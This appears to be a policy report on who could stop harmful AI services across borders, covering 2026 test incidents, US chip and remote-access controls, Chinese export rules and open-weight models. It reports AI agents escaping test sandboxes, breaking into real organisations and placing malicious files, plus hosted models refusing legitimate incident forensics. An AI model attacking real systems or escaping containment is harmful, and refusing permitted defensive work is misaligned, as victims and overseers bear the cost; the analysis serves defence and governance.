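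Meta has revealed even less. It confirmed on 5 August that a model had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called its statement "very brief and vague". Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account. Senator Blunt Rochester's office responded with a letter (2026) calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties, none of which would have stopped a running agent that week.

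AISI was much faster. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs, in ten of which agents acted against real people or organisations. The activity continued from 25 to 28 July, when the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It ended every run within an hour of the alert. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute also disabled access to the tested models for all its users that day and briefed authorities including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Britain is not the home state of Anthropic or OpenAI, but a British body was running the agents, so it could stop them without asking either company or the US government.

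Detecting a problem usually took longer than stopping the test. Once they knew something was wrong, AISI stopped its tests within an hour and Anthropic within a day. The detection times come from tests with some normal safeguards switched off, and Anthropic found that the filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents, so detection may be faster for a publicly sold model. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, so detection could take longer if an agent tries to hide.

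### Which governments found out

Hugging Face is the only main victim whose identity and location are public. Anthropic declined to name the organisations its models had entered, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and neither Google nor Meta has identified the companies involved in its tests. There may be good reasons for this, as a company that was just broken into will not want to publicise its weaknesses. But it means a government cannot know whether an American model attacked organisations in its country unless the victims or the developer tell it.

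Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, warned on 31 July that the OpenAI incident had affected more organisations than first reported (*OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). Its notice relayed OpenAI's public disclosures and came ten days after the company's first announcement and 18 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It was useful to Thai companies that wanted to check their systems, but much too late for a request to stop the agents.

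### Which attacks a stop at the source could end

Stopping the agents at the source worked at AISI because their operators noticed them while they were still active. It could also have worked at OpenAI, because those agents ran on the company's own systems. Ending the tests on 27 June and not resuming them would very likely have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A government order after Hugging Face published its account would have achieved little, because the attack was over and nobody knew which company to send the order to.

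Anthropic's runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A developer watching them live could have stopped them in that time. A foreign victim would have had to notice the attack and persuade its own government to contact the US government, which would then have had to contact Anthropic. This would have been hard to do in 34 hours even if the victims had noticed immediately.

Some harm happens even faster. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a malicious file that Claude had placed on a public site ran on 15 real systems before the site's security software removed it, about an hour after it appeared. No official could have issued a shutdown order in that time, but this automatic defence on the receiving side limited the damage. In an incident at AISI, a volunteer who maintained a piece of public software refused malicious code that an agent had submitted.

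Google says its model stopped by itself once it determined that its targets were real, and one of Anthropic's models did the same. Relying on models to stop themselves would be unwise, because when Anthropic reran its model from points in the same incident, the model continued the attack in most cases.

Faster detection at the source would help more than faster government orders. Anthropic has tested new monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. AISI is introducing live monitoring of its tests. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the delay while people on call decide whether to act. Such a system could stop an attack on a hospital in Nairobi many hours sooner if the attack came from OpenAI's machines. But if the system also covered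 a public AI service, a false alarm could cut off a hospital in Lyon that uses the service before anyone had considered whether the shutdown was justified.

Stopping a model does not repair the damage it has already done. Hugging Face had to replace stolen passwords and keys and rebuild the affected machines. In AISI's tests, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so another attacker might do the same after the original agent had stopped. The victim's own staff have to do this work, wherever the shutdown order came from.

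A distant state therefore needs its own defences against attacks that finish within hours, attacks from unidentified sources, and agents that have moved to machines beyond the host state's reach. For cases where people cannot regain control at all, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends investing immediately in resilience to reduce the number of systems an AI could attack.

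Those defences may depend on foreign AI. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, it first used frontier models hosted by other companies. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A hospital that relied on a single American model to investigate attacks could meet the same refusals, and would lose the tool if officials stopped the attack by withdrawing that model from everyone.

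## What do controls on chips and remote computing add?

The order against Anthropic and the two bills in Congress all deal with models. The United States also controls who may obtain the chips that models run on, and this control still applies once the chips are in other countries. American officials need Malaysia's consent to enter a data centre there, but they can decide whether it gets its next shipment of chips.

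### How an export licence follows a chip

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy a thousand Nvidia chips for a data centre in Johor. The seller checks whether the chips are on the US Commerce Department's list of controlled goods, then considers where they are going, who will use them and for what. If any of these factors means a licence is required, the seller applies to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as requiring the buyer to keep records, admit inspectors or not transfer the chips to anyone else.

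American law still applies after the sale. If the Malaysian company sells the chips to a firm in Shenzhen, that is a re-export and needs an American licence, even though neither firm is American. An "in-country transfer", which includes a change of user or purpose within Malaysia, can also need a licence.

Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, so many never enter the United States. The bureau regulates them through its foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology. The rule still applies worldwide to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

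These rules are extraterritorial, and the United States cannot enforce them by seizing chips in Johor. It can prosecute people who come within its reach, fine companies that do business in America, and stop supplying the buyer. Cutting off supply is a serious threat because few AI data centres use chips designed elsewhere.

The host state may also enforce the controls. On 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company, and six related entities over the risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users. Malaysia's trade ministry responded by having its investment authority tell data-centre operators not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them with services (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

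### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to apply this system to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send advanced chips to any country and also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025).

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, France and Japan, could buy chips with few limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Everyone else, including Malaysia, Kenya and the Emirates, faced a cap, which for most countries was the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations" could get large clusters of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls,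 New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

Companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission removed the export category for model weights, so a developer no longer needs a licence specific to weights to put a closed frontier model in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department can still write to a single company, as it did to Anthropic.

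### Renting instead of buying

Since November 2023, companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country have needed an American licence to obtain advanced chips. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that their subsidiaries need one too, wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary would therefore need a licence to buy H100s for use in Johor, but could rent them from a Malaysian company without one.

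Until November 2026, American controls did not stop a foreign data centre from giving a customer remote access to chips that no one could lawfully ship to that customer, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. This gap came from opinions of 2009 and 2014 in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated remote computing as a service rather than an export. Chinese companies reportedly leased computing power across South-East Asia.

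The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close the gap by letting the bureau license remote access as it licenses shipments. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still a bill on 25 June, when FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Like the two shutdown bills, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

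The bureau could use the new power only if it found that remote use might seriously endanger American security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A danger to hospitals in Nairobi would count only if American officials saw it as a foreign-policy problem. The act would also cover remote access to software, which could give Commerce firmer legal ground for another order like the one in June. Cutting off a country that depends on American models could then be easier to defend in court.

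### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, before the Senate had acted and before the public had a chance to comment. It controls chips according to who will use them, but does not make renting access to them an export.

A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. More than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, are under such embargoes, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Officials decide applications case by case.

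"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster note that the limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones that operate as one.

An operator that buys chips for local customers would need a licence to rent them to a Chinese developer later. Operators that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts.

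Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files certain reports. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restores older licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so the planned Gulf data centres depend on American licences.

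| Example | Licence needed under the rule? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian university buys advanced chips for its own research | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five listed countries |
| Google buys the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia | No, if the seller reports it | Google has its headquarters in the United States |
| A Kenyan operator buys chips to serve local hospitals | No | Kenya is not listed and the customers are Kenyan |
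| The Kenyan operator rents 1,000 H100s to an AI developer in Beijing | Yes | The customer is Chinese and the capacity is above the limit |
| It rents them to a Chinese online shop to recommend products | No | The rule exempts commercial recommender systems |
| An American company's agent attacks Kenyan hospitals from Virginia | No | The rule does not deal with how anyone's model behaves |

The bureau also warns governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system. Washington could threaten similar measures to make a host state close a data centre that was endangering a third country, but the rule provides for such measures only in response to evasion of its own terms.

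### What third countries gain

Kenya, in the last row of the table, gets nothing from the rule. An American company could even run the agent from Johor on new chips without a licence, because the exemption depends on where the company is headquartered. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's purpose as keeping sensitive American technology from being used to threaten US national security.

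Kenya may still benefit when its interests coincide with American ones. The bureau wants to deny US adversaries computing power for cyberattacks, better weapons and disinformation, any of which they could also use against Kenya. For example, the rule would make it harder for a Chinese company to use rented chips to train a hacking model for its government. This could protect Kenya even if its officials didn't know about the model or ask Washington for help.

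The rule is better suited to preventing training than preventing attacks. At typical efficiency, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a model would fall under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. But a few hundred chips can run many copies of a finished model, and an attacker could apparently stay below the limit by renting that many from each of several unconnected data centres. Splitting the work this way would hinder an attack much less than it would hinder training, because chips that train a model have to exchange data constantly, while separate agents can work from separate sites.

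Chips already in place are another weak point. The bureau's May guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. The November deadline is stricter, but the threat of future export restrictions puts little pressure on an operator not planning to buy more chips. The bureau also has no practical way to stop smuggled or Chinese-made chips inside China.

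The rule could also disrupt services in countries it does not target. Suppose a clinic in Indonesia uses a Chinese company's model that runs in Johor. If the data centre cannot get a licence to keep serving the company, the company will have to move the model or withdraw it. The clinic could lose the service because of who supplied it, even if the model had never done anything dangerous.

### Conditions on the buyer

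A licence could protect third countries better if the US Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions for that purpose. It has already attached conditions about security. Under a 2024 programme that approved trusted data centres in advance, host countries had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). For certain chips going to China, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires buyers to check their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

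A future licence could require the operator to report serious incidents to every affected government, keep someone on call at all hours and stop a specified job within an hour. A shutdown across several countries can be delayed when a local manager has to consult a lawyer before obeying an order from abroad. The licence would deal with this cause of delay because the operator would have accepted the duty when it bought the chips. It would also apply to foreign companies that run their own copies of a model, which an order to the developer might not reach.

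However, the operator would owe this duty to the United States, so a Kenyan minister could not enforce it. American officials could also invoke the same condition to turn off a service that Kenyan hospitals needed. Those officials would lose some of their influence once the chips arrived, though most operators will want newer chips within a few years. A host government could reduce these problems by writing the same duties into its own law, which its own officials could enforce.

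### Finding a chip from a distance

Conditions are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips, make chipmakers report possible diversion, and have Commerce study further methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The previous week, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. In July, Senate negotiators planned to add the bill to the annual defence act, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks' website, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

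The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists three acceptable methods: on-site inspections, regular certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" checks. In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times its reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Johor could answer a server in Singapore almost at once, but one in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be busy.

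*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated location checks on H100s. These checks cannot show who is using a chip, so a chip in Johor would pass even if an attacker in another country had rented it. But the records could at least give host states a list of the buildings that contain advanced chips. Malaysia had to ask the United States which firms were importing them.

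The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the checks could give attackers a new way into the computers of America and its allies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that ping-based checks protect privacy and would let the United States approve more exports with less fear of smuggling. That could be a good trade for a country such as Malaysia, which would give up some secrecy about its data centres in return for more chips.

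### Turning a chip off from a distance

None of the three methods named in the draft would let anyone disable a chip. Disabling chips remotely would require another mechanism, such as making them stop working unless they received a new digital permit every few weeks. Whoever issued the permits could then shut down those chips in any country without sending anyone into the building.

Such permits would work poorly in an emergency. An agent can do damage within hours, long before a permit lasting several weeks expires. If the permits lasted only an hour, a broken cable or a fault at the issuer could shut down every hospital service that depended on the chips. A chip that stopped immediately on command would avoid this trade-off, but an agent or operator could try to block the command.

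Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips had no kill switches and should have none, because hackers and hostile states could exploit such switches. Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, as customers abroad may not want a chip that the US government can turn off. But the risk is real, since anyone who stole the means to issue shutdown commands could disable data centres in many countries at once.

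China has treated the possibility of remote shutdown as a threat to its security. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk that the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, could be tracked and shut down remotely. Other buyers have similar reasons for concern, since a government that buys its own chips to keep a hospital system running during a dispute with the United States would gain little if American officials could disable the chips.

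### The cost to Malaysia

Malaysia's data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion).

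Financing problems began before the rule was public. By 13 November, bankers reported that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). An unnamed former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". Both figures are rough guesses made at a nervous time. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left.

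Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply with the new restrictions. He was still asking Washington what they meant for licences and for services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips US companies make in the country go only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips for their own markets. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar was talking about chip manufacturing, but Malaysia's data centres have no more room to bargain.

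The rule may change who runs Malaysia's computers more than how many the country has. Google, which has a $15 billion project there, can keep importing chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. Many of the threatened projects were going to serve Chinese customers, so Malaysian hospitals may not lose any computing power they use today. But if American companies build what Malaysian ones cannot, the United States will have more power to shut down models running in Johor, whether they are dangerous or useful.

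A Malaysian company or university with its own chips could keep a model running after a foreign supplier had cut off its service, but it now needs an American licence to buy the advanced chips required. Other governments that want their own computers in case of an American cut-off could face the same requirement, because the Commerce Secretary can add their countries to the list.

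## Who could stop Chinese models and openly released ones?

A government that manages to buy chips still needs a model to run on them, and the most capable models it can download are Chinese. An American shutdown order would not stop those models or the services that Chinese companies run from data centres in China.

### Chinese powers over an AI service

If the agent that disabled the three hospitals had used a model running in Hangzhou rather than Virginia, China would be both host and home state, and its police could enter the data centre. The hospitals' government would still want to know which rule might lead the police to enter.

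China's closest equivalent to a shutdown rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and were China's first regulation specific to generative AI, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Article 21 lets the authorities order a company to suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. But article 2 limits the measures to services for the public in mainland China. If a company offered a model only to customers abroad, the measures would not apply, whatever the model did there.

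China also has broader powers under its Cybersecurity Law, which lets the State Council, the country's cabinet, approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area during a major public-security incident. Officials could presumably use this to isolate a data centre. However, the law allows such restrictions only to protect national security and public order in China, so a foreign government might have to persuade Beijing that the attack threatened China too.

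Most of the enforcement that Chinese regulators publicise concerns services for people in China. Shanghai's internet regulator has run special enforcement actions to make generative AI companies follow the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). In April 2026 the national regulator penalised three apps, including ByteDance's video editor CapCut, over the labelling of AI-generated content, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026). There is no well-known case of Chinese officials stopping a model because it was harming people in another country. The lack of a known case is weak evidence of what they would do, since officials might stop a model by phoning the company's executives, which might leave no public trace.

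The case of Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, reveals more about how far Beijing's power extends. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026) reports that Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that the deal was off.

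China got its way even though the company was in Singapore and the buyer was American. But it was protecting its own technology, and it took months to decide. A hospital under attack would need Beijing to act within hours to protect people in another country.

### What Announcement No. 48 would control

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed controls on AI technology that leaves the country. Their *Announcement No. 48* (2026) would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to Rong, a large model would need a licence if it met any one of these conditions:

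- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.
- Its developer trained it on China's "important data", a legal category of sensitive information.

The draft would completely ban the export of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category.

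The first threshold is almost the same as the one in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, but the Chinese draft would also cover models that used less computing power. Rong lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten, so a limit on size alone would have missed it. The ranking condition is also flawed because a model can drop out of the top ten when rivals release better ones, and different rankings give different results.

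The draft would treat foreign use of a restricted model as an export only when restricted technology moves from China to another country, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said in an interview published by CCTV News (*Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue*, 2026).

| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They use it through an app, a website or an API, the channel through which other software sends it requests | No licence |
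| They run a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence |
| The Chinese company runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Another company runs it on its own servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| The developer publishes its weights | Automatic licence |
| Its weights are already public | No licence |

The easiest way to put a closed Chinese frontier model in another country would therefore be to leave the Chinese company in charge of it. Baidu could probably run ERNIE 5.0 in its own data centre in Kenya with an automatic licence, while a Kenyan cloud company that wanted its own copy would have to apply for an ordinary licence. If Baidu ran the model, Kenyan officials could close the data centre, but China could still order Baidu to stop or withdraw it.

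China's draft would control the weights but not ordinary use, so the catalogue would not cut off a hospital in Lyon that used a Chinese model over the internet. American policy is nearly the reverse. In June the United States required a licence for foreigners to use two models, and in November it abolished its export category for the weights of closed models.

However, the catalogue would do little to stop an attack run from inside China. If an agent in Hangzhou broke into a hospital in Nairobi, its model would never leave China, so there would be no export to control. The spokesperson did give safety reasons for the draft, including keeping AI under human control and keeping dangerous tools from malicious groups. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for finding security flaws. These controls could protect Kenya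 from a criminal who wanted to buy such tools from a Chinese company.

### The registration duty and what comes next

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The Commerce Ministry can extend the requirement to other situations by notice. The company must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October.

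The announcement does not expressly let the ministry refuse a registration, but it gives officials advance notice of a transfer and so a chance to object. So far they seem to have let releases go ahead. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "China AI Ban" About?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television and had an obvious interest in reassuring foreign customers, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's new model GLM-5.3 was also available to download by 22 October.

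The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, so the licence requirements remain a proposal. The previous revision took a little over six months, from a draft on 2 January 2025 (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*) to the ministries' *Announcement on Adjusting the Catalogue* (2025), which took effect on 15 July, the day they published it. At the same pace, the new controls would start in late April 2027, perhaps with no notice of the exact date.

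The final rules could be stricter. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026), Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance since June, and one option was to keep the most capable future models inside China. The October draft stops well short of that. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for openness in a July speech but also for security and control, and argues that the government has not decided how to balance them. Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not shutting off open models now but is making clear that it can.

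It can do so only for models that developers have not yet released.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

People who have downloaded a model's weights can run it without contacting the developer again, so the developer cannot stop them by suspending an account or shutting down a central service. A government can order the developer to delete the weights from its website, but this does not affect copies that others have already downloaded.

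Those copies are easy to store, since at one byte per parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running the model is harder, because its weights have to fit in the processors' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it would take at least 20 of them. Most hospitals do not own that many, but a ministry, a university or a criminal group could rent them. Even the American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, roughly 760 H100s per data centre, allows almost forty copies to run in each one.

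Governments and companies still have a few ways to limit the use of a published model, such as acting against the websites that distribute it. According to Rong, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full weights are on Hugging Face, which is based in New York, so the United States could try to make an American company remove a Chinese model. Removal would stop some new users from getting the model, especially in the first hours after release. Others could find it on a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or copy it from someone who already had it.

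Once someone has traced an attack to a cloud customer running the model, the cloud operator can turn off that customer's machines. But the developer has no complete list of the operators whose machines run its model, so nobody can contact them all at once.

The developer or its home state can also withhold later versions, but this would do nothing to stop an attack in progress.

An open-weight model can therefore be stopped for everyone only before its developer publishes it. China's draft would add a formal step at that point, but little safety checking. The spokesperson described a process so quick that a company could publish almost as soon as it had filed. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) confirms that the automatic licence would cover future open releases, even of models above the 2-trillion-parameter limit.

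### How far the open models trail

By a rough estimate, the best open-weight models in late 2026 are some months behind the best closed ones, though the gap varies by task. In June, security executives told the Commerce Secretary that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. At the time, Chinese developers were building much larger models to catch up with their American rivals while still competing on price, according to Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. Anthropic found no gap between Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 on the task that alarmed American officials that month.

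The gap between closed and open models limits what an American shutdown order can achieve. If open models are six months behind, withdrawing a closed model because it is good at attacking hospitals might give hospitals about six months to fix their systems before anyone can download a similar one. If the gap on that skill is zero, the order takes the model away from defenders and leaves attackers with an equally good substitute.

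A state that relies on open models also has to accept being some months behind the newest closed ones. The delay should matter little to a hospital that wants to summarise patient records, but it could matter a great deal if the hospital has to defend itself against an attacker using the newest closed model.

### Do open models make a distant state safer?

The best argument for relying on openly released models comes from the US order against Anthropic in June, which made Fable 5 unavailable for nineteen days. A hospital in Lyon running a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines could have kept using it throughout, and neither the US nor the Chinese government could have taken it away. Thorbecke worries about the start-ups and research institutions around the world that have come to depend on open Chinese models, but they would keep the models they already had even if China ended new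 releases.

They would still depend on other countries for chips, and often for repairs and expertise. This dependence is less dangerous in a sudden dispute because installed machines keep running. A government would have months or years to find replacements, rather than the hours Anthropic's customers had.

The argument against openness is that the same hospital could not get a dangerous model withdrawn. Attackers can download it too, as Webster notes, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, it could still have closed its own service in June, but anyone with a copy could have kept running the model.

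Open release also makes unintended faults harder to correct. Suppose a model miscalculates drug doses. The developer of a closed model can fix it for every hospital at once, or withdraw it until a fix is ready. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but cannot make hospitals install it and may not know which ones to warn.

The protection that open weights give against being cut off probably matters more than keeping a model from attackers when the model is no better than those already public, because withholding it would not hinder them much. But if a model would give attackers a major new ability, a distant state would have good reason to want the developer to keep the weights closed, at least until defenders had prepared, even though its own hospitals would then depend on the developer. Neither the American bills nor the Chinese draft gives distant states a formal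 say in that decision.

### American, Chinese or downloaded

A hospital group in Nairobi could use an American or Chinese model over the internet, or run a downloaded model on machines in Kenya. The table covers the case in which the American and Chinese models are closed and no copies have left their developers' control.

| | American model running in the United States | Chinese model running in China | Open-weight model running in Kenya |
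|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the service the hospitals use? | The developer, the operator or the US government | The developer, the operator or the Chinese government | The hospitals, their operator or the Kenyan government |
| Who can stop the model everywhere? | The developer, by choice or under US pressure | The developer, by choice or under Chinese pressure | Nobody |
| Has a government cut off foreign users? | Yes, in June 2026 | No well-known case | It cannot cut off an existing copy |
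| Could foreign victims rely on a shutdown rule? | The two bills would allow an order to protect them but not require one | The main AI rule covers only services for the public in mainland China | Kenyan law covers copies in Kenya, and other copies depend on the states hosting them |
| Who controls improvements to the model? | The developer and the US government | The developer and the Chinese government | Kenyan engineers can modify it, but new versions depend on the developer |

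So far, the United States has cut off foreign users of a frontier model and China apparently has not. This does not show that Chinese services are more dependable. China's draft does not restrict online access, but the ministries can change the catalogue, and the government has many other ways to pressure a Chinese company. If it did cut off foreign users, they would probably find it harder to learn why, and they could not count on domestic pressure like that which Americans put on their government in June.

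The hospitals could also use a closed model for most work and keep a downloaded one ready in case they lost access. The backup would be somewhat less capable and would cost money to maintain, but no single foreign decision could leave them without any model.

None of these choices determines which model an attacker uses. Kenya could buy all its AI services from American companies and still be attacked with a Chinese open-weight model running on rented machines in Brazil. Kenya would then need Brazil's help, and the two countries might have no agreement about AI.

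## What can a country without compute or developers do on its own?

Kenya may have to ask Brazil for help against a model running on Brazilian machines, but it can use its own law without waiting for an answer. Its government can block an AI service at home, set conditions for selling one there, claim jurisdiction over foreign developers, and make Kenyan computer systems harder to attack. The first three tools work best on companies that want something from Kenya, such as customers. They are less effective against an AI agent that breaks into a Nairobi hospital from abroad, because it doesn't need access to the Kenyan market.

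| Tool | What it can stop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Block a service at home | Most ordinary use inside the country | Attacks from abroad, users who evade the block, downloaded models |
| Set conditions for selling into the market | Sales of models that break the rules | Attacks from abroad, companies that do not sell there |
| Claim power over foreign developers | Misconduct by companies with staff, money or customers in the country | Companies with none of these, and most attacks already under way |
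| Harden domestic systems | Some attacks from any source | Attacks that find a remaining weakness |

### Blocking a service at home

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users, then added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. It reopened the service on 28 April.

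OpenAI complied with the order because it wanted Italian customers, but determined Italians could still use the model. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of tools for getting around blocks, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a request appear to come from another country.

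The Chinese developer DeepSeek was less cooperative. When the Garante asked in January 2025 what it did with Italians' data, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. People who had already installed the app could still use it at first. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so anyone in Italy with enough chips could run a copy.

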